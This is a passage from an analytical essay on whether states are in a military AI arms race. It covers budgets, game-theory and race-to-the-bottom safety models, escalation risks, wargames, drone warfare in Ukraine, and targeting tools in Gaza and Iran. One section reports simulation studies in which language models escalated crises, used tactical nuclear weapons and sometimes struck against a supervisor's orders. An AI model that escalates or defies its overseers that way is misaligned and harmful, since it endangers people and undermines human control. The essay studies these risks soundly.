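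All this assumes that Congress provides the money. Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the ordinary budget. The rest, and all of the $48.9 billion for AI, was requested through a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In October 2026 Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion of reconciliation money for autonomous systems, as a one-time investment. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the budget request, but the official documents place that sum in the reconciliation request, so Hegseth was probably referring to the same money.

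Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the bill the department would give up some of its "exquisite" (very advanced and expensive) weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The army would have more drones, but total spending would not rise. Wallace would have called this modernisation rather than an arms race, though the distinction might not reassure a rival facing the drones.

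The whole defence request for 2027 was about 42% larger than the 2026 budget, an increase that also exceeds Wallace's threshold. Much of the increase is unrelated to AI, including $48.7 billion for critical minerals and about $30 billion for barracks and other buildings in poor condition. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the reliance on one-time money and noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them. The committee's own bill was the largest of its kind in American history after adjusting for inflation, but it came to 3.22% of national income, substantially below the Cold War average. An arms race requires spending to keep rising for years, so a single large request is weak evidence of one.

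### China, Russia and Ukraine

An arms race needs at least two participants, and China does not publish a comparable breakdown of its military spending. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws instead on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. These include requests for AI in every domain of warfare. Many are for software that combines data from different sensors or helps commanders make decisions, including decisions about targets.

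Another CSET study counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to defence. The Chinese armed forces have also been adopting commercial language models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

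These studies are good evidence that China is arming itself with AI on a large scale, and unlike the American drone budgets, they cover AI specifically. But they count documents, so a contract for a small piece of software counts as much as one for a large system. Two years of notices are also weak evidence about growth. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is between Wallace's normal rate and his arms-race rate. The official figure may leave out some military spending, so the test of simultaneous growth has no firm result for the two countries that people most often describe as racing.

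Drone production has grown much faster in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that production would increase about tenfold in 2024. The following month Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make four million a year. These are leaders' wartime statements, and Zelensky was describing capacity, not deliveries. The figures cover drones of all kinds, most of which soldiers steer, so they can't be used to count autonomous weapons.

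Russia and Ukraine meet Wallace's condition that each side arms because of the other. But countries at war rapidly increase production of anything that works, from artillery shells to armoured vehicles. Russian and Ukrainian drones are therefore better evidence of how quickly countries can produce these weapons once they want them than of a peacetime AI race.

### Whether states are arming because of one another

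The war has influenced armies elsewhere, which makes the American motives harder to interpret. The Department of War cited "lessons learned from recent conflicts" to justify mass purchases of small drones. Benjamin Jensen, an expert on future war at a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose that Iran had used drones costing about $100,000 to destroy radars worth millions. An army might buy a weapon because it has seen the weapon succeed, even if no rival has many of them.

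Other evidence suggests rivalry. Breaking Defense reports that the programme before the current drone initiative was meant especially for the Pacific, which suggests its planners had China in mind as the opponent. The Department of War said its AI projects were needed to "stay ahead of our adversaries". The Senate Appropriations Committee cited China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons for its bill. China's 2017 AI plan gave other countries' strategies as a reason for China to have one, but the procurement studies mostly show that the Chinese armed forces wanted software to speed up decisions and make operations more precise.

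Some of the pressure to spend is domestic. The Pentagon advertised its 2027 budget as a source of hundreds of thousands of jobs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have promoted the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cited China's possible dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. These executives and investors may sincerely fear China, but they also gain from government contracts and light regulation. Wallace's definition would exclude any spending that lobbying explains.

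The United States and China therefore qualify as comparable rivals, and American funding requests have grown abnormally fast. It is uncertain whether Chinese spending on military AI has grown at a similar rate, and how much of either country's effort is a reaction to the other. An arms race in military AI is plausible in the future, but it is doubtful that the competition so far is one.

### Whether talk of a race can produce one

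Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race from those of describing AI as a race. They argued that the description could itself encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that it was not all rhetoric, because companies and governments had changed their strategies, but they wanted researchers to look for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. CNAS (2019) summarised a similar argument by Scharre, who thought that the perception of a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on more recent essays from Cambridge, which warn that the idea of a race can become self-fulfilling even if it is inaccurate.

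In Richardson's model, misjudging a rival's strength can be enough to start an arms race, because a government can react only to its own estimate of its rival's arms. The two states with k = 0.2 would both settle at 100 if their estimates were accurate. If each always believes the other has twice as many arms as it really has, both react as if k were 0.4, and neither settles. With these numbers, the rivalry becomes a runaway race once each state overestimates the other's arms by more than half. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and although the gap did not exist, fear of it helped to justify a large American build-up.

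Military AI is easy to exaggerate because outsiders cannot count software as they count missiles, but there is little evidence that talk of an arms race has enlarged any country's arsenal. Governments may talk of a race to justify purchases they already wanted. The effect on safety is better documented, since Hegseth's strategy expressly cited the race as a reason to accept more risk.

The case for a treaty requires states to react to one another, at least if the treaty is meant to restrain competition, but it does not require spending to pass Wallace's threshold. Each government gives up something in return for limits on the others, and those limits are worth little to a government that would want the weapons whatever its rivals did. In the example with k = 0.2, a state whose rival gave up all its arms would let its own stock fall from 100 to about 33. If k were zero, its stock would stay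 at 100. Evidence that armies want drones because drones work is therefore a bigger problem for supporters of a treaty than a small AI budget is.

A merely perceived race could also justify an agreement, though perhaps a different kind. If governments are overestimating each other, they mainly need reliable information. Scharre suggested that joint declarations, codes of conduct and voluntary openness about testing could help. A treaty with inspections might provide better information, but its supporters would have to explain why these less demanding measures are not enough.

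Scharre also advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", since such claims may encourage rivals to take shortcuts. This is awkward for campaigners, who have used the phrase since 2015 to explain why a treaty is urgent. They could make about as strong a case by claiming only that when one state arms itself with AI, others have a reason to follow, and that rules are easier to agree on before they do.

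## Why a race could leave every participant less safe

Scharre preferred to call the competition in AI a security dilemma, in which two states may both act sensibly and still end up less safe. This can happen even between states that only want to defend themselves, because neither can be sure what the other intends. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones. Military AI may meet both conditions. A swarm of drones that guards one coast could attack another, and nobody can tell from the outside what its software will do.

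### Two versions of the dilemma

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race for autonomous weapons or hold back. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for a state.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because A would race even if it were sure that B would hold back. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 1 point for racing.

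Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the lead would be small or would not last. If B holds back, A prefers 3 to 2.5 and holds back too. If B races, A still prefers 2 to 1 and races. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does, so the problem is trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A. Racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is therefore better for A when p is above two-thirds. The remedy is reassurance, such as inspections or open testing, and a penalty may be unnecessary.

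Robert Work described something like the second case in March 2016. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) reports that he conceded the United States might have to rethink its own limits on delegating lethal decisions to machines if a competitor were more willing to do so. A government that takes this view would race mainly out of fear that others will.

### Haste

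Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how rivals come to trade safety for speed. They had in mind a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI, but thought the model could apply to any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. They made the following assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
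- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. The team is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at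 s = μ/(en). More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less safety, although every team takes full precautions if the formula gives 1 or more.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
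| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals makes disaster more likely in all three rows. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is very capable and has no need to take risks. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risks with five teams drop to 20%, 44% and 45%.

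In the model, knowing how close a rival is can make a race more dangerous. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without any such information has less reason to. Openness may therefore not always calm a race, since inspectors who revealed how close two armies were could make both hurry. The model does not cover inspections of the precautions themselves, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more care than competition would otherwise allow.

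The model applies only loosely to armed forces. Military AI has no point at which one side wins everything, and a faulty drone is more likely to kill nearby soldiers or civilians than to ruin every country at once. Haste also makes mutual racing worse but does little to reduce the temptation of a lone lead in the first payoff table, because a state racing alone could take its time.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to be careful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz points out that militaries want their systems to work. They test new equipment strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has slowed its adoption in the United States. But Horowitz recalls that in 2003 Patriot missile crews trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and fired on their own side. He thinks the risk is greatest when enthusiasm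 leads a military to deploy software with unsolved reliability problems. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy makes this more likely because it accepts more risk for the sake of speed.

### Escalation at machine speed

A race could also produce weapons that work as designed but start or widen a war that nobody wanted. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, set out how this might happen. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban. Their argument goes as follows:

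1. In a crisis, two hostile states deploy swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other.
2. Each swarm has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because waiting could mean losing the swarm.
3. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or simply malfunctions, and opens fire.
4. The other swarm detects an attack and fires back.
5. The two sides are fighting before any commander has had time to check what happened.

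Neither side could test in advance how its military AI would interact with the other's, because it would have only its own software. Altmann and Sauer offer two civilian precedents for such interactions. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. On 6 May 2010, automated trading played an essential part in a "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange. Circuit breakers suspended trading that day, but no authority could step in to halt a battle between two states.

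Both precedents show that programs can drive each other to absurd results, but not how often weapons would. An army could build in a delay or require a person's approval, but the delay would put it at a disadvantage against an enemy whose machines do not wait. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism operates only when both sides have such weapons.

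RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, identifies further dangers for the United States and Russia. A state that feared losing a war fought at machine speed could be tempted to strike first. Machines programmed to exploit every opening might also attack during a pause that a diplomat would recognise as a signal of restraint.

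Laird thought policymakers should perhaps worry most about conventional attacks that look like nuclear ones. In his example, Russia has invaded the Baltic states and NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO wants only to drive out the invaders. But Russia relies on some of the same kinds of systems to protect and control its nuclear weapons, so its leaders might conclude that they must use those weapons before they lose them.

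Laird also doubted that Russia would try to match American autonomous weapons. He expected it to rely more on nuclear arms and hypersonic missiles, which it could better afford. If he is right, an American lead in AI could result in more Russian nuclear weapons, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover.

Horowitz argues, however, that software which recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, making a hasty response to a false alarm less likely. During the Cold War people caught such errors. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Software could help an officer in Petrov's position recognise a false alarm, or could lead the officer to trust a mistaken warning. It would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is almost no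 data from real ones.

The hopeful and worried arguments concern different timescales. A ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so saving a few minutes is valuable. When two swarms meet, however, a person may have no time to act. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to decide whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely overall.

### RAND's wargame

With no real war between autonomous forces to study, researchers have turned to wargames. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), people played out a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives the moves:

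1. The United States and Japan held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank a cargo ship with no crew.
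4. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine that did have a crew, causing the first deaths.
6. China attacked the American and Japanese fleets with missiles. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

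RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, the two governments' different views of what losing a robot meant seem to have mattered at least as much. China may have thought that attacking machines carried little risk, but its opponents responded by sinking a submarine with people on board.

The game also suggests why it might be hard to keep people in charge. The American and Japanese players left most decisions to humans and put machines at risk, which RAND considered the less escalatory arrangement. China did more or less the reverse. The American and Japanese players ended up reacting to China's moves, and China largely decided when to escalate. A commander who learned from this would have a reason to delegate more decisions to machines, even though both sides would be safer if neither did.

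This was one exploratory game, and different players might have made different choices. Wargames also encourage players to act, when real leaders might wait. The game is therefore good evidence that such an escalation is possible, but not of how likely it is. Repeating a game with many teams can help. In one game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, played by 580 people in 115 teams, confidence led to riskier behaviour than fear did. Some of the most dangerous teams were confident that automating a nuclear launch would protect them.

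### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary states. These experiments are better evidence of the advice such models might give than of who would launch a weapon. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. A model could still influence the assessments and options that reach a leader.

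Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise early tests of AI models in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as decision-makers for rival nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones and nuclear strikes were rare. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models and found that they sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

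The experiment that attracted the most attention was *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

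Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's attacks or threats to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

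GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If the deadlines did increase nuclear use, the finding is relevant to an arms race, because a race puts decision-makers under time pressure.

Two later studies suggest that the behaviour is less fixed than these figures imply. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and put them to eight models in many variations, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It was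 also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

When researchers asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. A model this inconsistent would be a poor adviser even if it leaned towards peace. A model's answer can also depend on the language used, which should not matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models play the same crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

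The design of Payne's game may explain much of the violence. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The study included only a handful of runs, and League and Dawson do not claim to know which difference from Payne's design explains the different result. The finding is only partly reassuring, because real governments give their armed forces objectives.

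Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object more broadly that games between models provide information about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because they have learned from books on nuclear strategy, which cover threats at much greater length than accepting defeat. This is a good reason not to read Payne's percentages as a forecast of nuclear war, but it is less of a reason to trust the models as advisers, since an army that used them would get the same bias.

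### Spread to smaller states and armed groups

A race between large powers could also help others acquire autonomous weapons, as the open letter of 2015 warned. Altmann and Sauer explain that this would be easy because the weapons use parts that civilian companies already make in quantity. The price of lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. The remaining component is software, which thieves can copy.

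Once a leading state had shown that the weapons worked, other states could buy them, steal the code or add a simple target-recognition program to drones they already had. A terrorist group might not care whom it hit, so it could use weapons too unreliable for a professional army.

The evidence in 2017 came mostly from remotely controlled drones. Two countries were developing armed drones in 2001 and ten were in 2016, and Hamas, Hezbollah and the Islamic State had already used them. This is evidence that cheap weapons spread, but not that a race between the great powers caused it. Commercial demand for drones and sensors would have made the parts cheaper anyway. Small drones carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, and defenders can stop some of them with nets or lasers. Jamming the radio link works against a drone that needs an operator but not against one that finds its own target, so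 autonomy would be a real gain for an armed group.

The spread of military AI makes the leading states less safe because they face more possible attackers and because more pairs of states have machines that could trigger each other. Three rivals form three pairs, while ten form 45. Spread also makes a lead less valuable, because others soon catch up. In the first payoff table, this would lower the 4 points for racing alone. If that payoff fell below 3, the states would face a problem of trust instead, and an agreement would be easier to reach.

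### Whether arms races lead to war

In 1979, Wallace studied whether arms races end in war by examining 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82%) led to war. Of the other 71 disputes, only three (4%) led to war.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted each world war many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such linked disputes and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made war more likely before 1945 but found little sign of this afterwards, possibly because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. Scholars still disagree about the size of the effect. It is also unclear whether build-ups cause wars, since states may arm because they expect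 a war that would have come anyway.

None of these wars involved AI, so the statistics are only weak evidence that an AI race would lead to war. If Laird is right to worry that autonomous weapons would threaten the nuclear forces that have made leaders careful, the finding about the years after 1945 is less reassuring for the United States, Russia and China.

Supporters of military AI argue that arming can prevent war, because an enemy who expects to lose will not attack. Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, accepts that many arms races wasted money and made war more likely. But he thinks a state that only wants security may be right to race if attack has the advantage, if the state is declining while a rival rises, or if new technology is making its weapons obsolete. Many American officials would say that at least the last condition applies to the United States. A state that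 held back while its rival armed could invite an attack, which is why holding back alone scores only 1 in the payoff table.

It is less certain that autonomous weapons deter attacks well. RAND concluded from its wargame that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An attack on a crewed warship endangers the sailors on board, so an enemy can expect a strong response.

The effect of a lead also depends on how secure the other side feels. Horowitz expects nuclear states to take fewer risks with AI if they trust their ability to retaliate, and thinks North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate. If an American lead grew large enough to make such a government doubt its deterrent, Americans could therefore be less safe, even if every American weapon worked perfectly.

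## The fear that autonomous systems will replace traditional warfare

Warnings about "killer robots" usually combine three claims:

- Machines will replace soldiers in combat.
- Combat will become so fast that people drop out of the decisions.
- Governments will start wars more readily because fewer of their own soldiers will die.

Any of these three claims could be true without the others. An army could keep all its infantry and let software choose every target, or send only machines into battle and have a person steer each one. Recent wars support them to very different degrees.

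### Where the claims come from

Two open letters made the phrase "third revolution in warfare" famous. The scientists' letter of 2015 noted that autonomous weapons had been described as the third such revolution, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. The 2017 letter from company founders to the UN warned that the weapons threatened to become that revolution, with fighting on a greater scale than ever and too fast for humans to comprehend. Neither letter predicted that soldiers would disappear, and they had not disappeared after the first two revolutions.

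Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for the stage that follows the "mechanised" warfare of tanks and aircraft and the "informatised" warfare of networks and guided weapons. According to China's 2019 defence white paper, "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Some Chinese scholars writing about it foresee a battlefield "singularity", when combat outpaces human thought. Much of the idea concerns command rather than robot armies. This fits the Chinese procurement notices from 2023 and 2024, many of which were for software to help officers decide faster.

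In Ukraine, replacing soldiers with machines is an aim rather than a fear. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with arms manufacturers. It found broad agreement, though no written strategy, that Ukraine should take its soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has many more soldiers.

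The idea that wars are more tempting when they demand less of citizens is much older than AI. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to bear the burdens of a war will hesitate to begin one. *The AI arms race* (2026), an article by the British campaign group ForcesWatch, applies this idea to autonomous weapons. Soldiers' deaths turn voters against a war, and remotely piloted drones already prevent many of them. But each of those drones still needs a trained pilot. A government could launch 10,000 autonomous drones without 10,000 pilots, and only its factories and money would limit how many.

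### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Drones have become the main cause of death and injury in the war between Russia and Ukraine. They caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French research institute cited in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Latvian intelligence put the share at 70 to 80% on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). By Ukraine's own count, drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties in September 2026, or 71% (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026).

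Ukraine has an interest in high numbers, and its units' recorded hits earn them points, which they exchange for equipment. But it also requires a video of each hit, and the share matches the outside estimates. These figures don't measure autonomy, however. Most of the drones are small "first-person-view" craft, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

Jamming is what has taken the pilot out of the last part of the flight. The pilot depends on a radio link, which tends to be weakest just before impact, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers. Last-stage guidance gets round this in four steps:

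1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area.
2. Software on a small onboard chip recognises objects such as vehicles and marks them on the screen.
3. The pilot chooses one, and the software locks on to it.
4. The software steers the drone into the target, even if the link fails.

According to the CSIS study, around the end of 2024 such software could lock on from about 1 km away in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions, and it raised the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need on average five to ten drones per successful strike without the software and fewer than two with it. This roughly matches the study's own estimate of eight or nine drones before and one or two after. Soldiers could learn to use the software in half an hour to a day.

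Because of these gains, guidance spread quickly once it worked. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Trench Art, a site that covers military technology, dates large-scale use of guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. Pilots can instead keep control of a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which no one can jam, but the cable limits the drone's range and can break.

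Like a loitering munition, a guided drone is an autonomous weapon only when software chooses the target. That could happen if the drone loses its link to the pilot before the pilot has picked a target, so the same drone might operate with or without autonomy. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that drones with such software still generally relied on an operator to identify the target. A Ukrainian programmer interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called this "task-level autonomy". Another developer said that both sides could already go further but did not do so widely.

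By late 2026 reports went further. Vasyl Martyshchenko, writing in Ukrainian for Radio Svoboda, described drones that find and hit a target without an operator. A soldier he quoted said that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away that the soldier may not see. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, wrote that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with self-guiding drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Such designs meet the usual definition of autonomous weapons. However, their existence does not prove that the drones used over Kyiv selected their own targets. If a drone guides itself to coordinates that a person entered, the person chose the target.

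### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, the number of targets put pressure on human judgement. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and equipment to attack, and one called Lavender to assess people. ForcesWatch quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that analysts had once produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year, but that in the eleven-day war of 2021 such a tool produced 100 in a day, and the military attacked half of them.

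Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets. Six intelligence officers, whom he did not name, made these allegations:

- Lavender analysed data on Gaza's population, such as phone use and personal contacts, and scored each person on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.
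- Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.
- The military knew that about 10% of the names were wrong.
- For a junior militant, commanders accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that the target met the legal definition. It also denied having a policy of killing people in their homes.

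ForcesWatch attributes the 10% error rate to the Israeli military's "own submissions", but the figure came from Abraham's anonymous sources, who described an internal check of several hundred names. It is therefore an allegation that outsiders cannot test against the system's records. In both accounts, software combined the intelligence and people approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on whether the software predicted who was a militant and how carefully anyone checked.

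Human review can prevent many errors or very few, depending on how well it is done. Suppose software puts forward 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong, and a person decides on each one without ever rejecting a correct name. Reviewers who catch 80 of the errors approve 920 names, 20 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch only five approve 995, 95 of them wrong. At 20 seconds per name, checking 60 names takes 20 minutes. One of Abraham's sources said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

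Automation bias could make reviewers trust the software too much even without time pressure. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, those who knew nothing were somewhat wary of it, and those who knew more were better calibrated, which suggests that training helps. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how intelligence officers behave in a war.

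### Maven in the Iran war

The American military used AI on a larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. By then Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing drone video, had become the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform built by Palantir. The Washington Post reported in March that the system included Claude, Anthropic's language model, although Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it. The newspaper's sources said the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would always decide what to shoot.

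ForcesWatch argues that American and Israeli forces could not have bombed at the pace they did without AI. They reportedly attacked 4,000 targets in four days, while the coalition against the Islamic State hit about 3,000 in its first six months. The campaign against the Islamic State is a poor comparison, because it was deliberately gradual and its targets were often hard to find. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American-led air forces used about 29,000 bombs and missiles in roughly a month, or nearly 1,000 a day, without machine learning. Several bombs may hit one target, so bombs per day and targets per day are not equivalent, but armed forces could clearly bomb very fast before they had AI. AI probably changes how many analysts such a campaign needs and how quickly it can find new targets once the planned ones run out.

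Language models can also invent facts, and when they summarize scattered reports, they may leave out the doubts in the originals. An officer who reads only the fluent summary has less reason to be suspicious. This risk is plausible, but the reports about Maven do not connect any particular mistaken strike in Iran to a language model.

ForcesWatch cites a Financial Times report that British ministers and many of their NATO counterparts openly question whether a person must approve each strike. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, has said of the army's targeting project, ASGARD, that "what took hours, now takes minutes".

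### Which systems were autonomous weapons

Most of the AI in these wars advised people or steered weapons that people had aimed.

| System | Who or what chose the target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender and the Gospel | Software recommended, an officer approved | Decision support |
| Maven with a language model | Software recommended, an officer approved | Decision support |
| Drones with last-stage guidance | The pilot | Not autonomous weapons |
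| Most Ukrainian ground robots | The operator | Remotely controlled |
| Drones reported to find and attack targets alone | Software | Autonomous weapons, if the reports are right |

The last row remains uncertain. As of August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any such use on the battlefield, according to Associated Press' *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* refers only to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous, AI-guided drones.

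Autonomous attacks are hard to confirm because the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or software picked its target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a link to its operator. News stories called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel did not say that the drone had attacked autonomously or that it had killed anyone.

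Speed and volume have therefore more often reduced people's role in decisions than eliminated it. This is still a serious loss of control, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender or Maven.

### Whether war becomes easier to start

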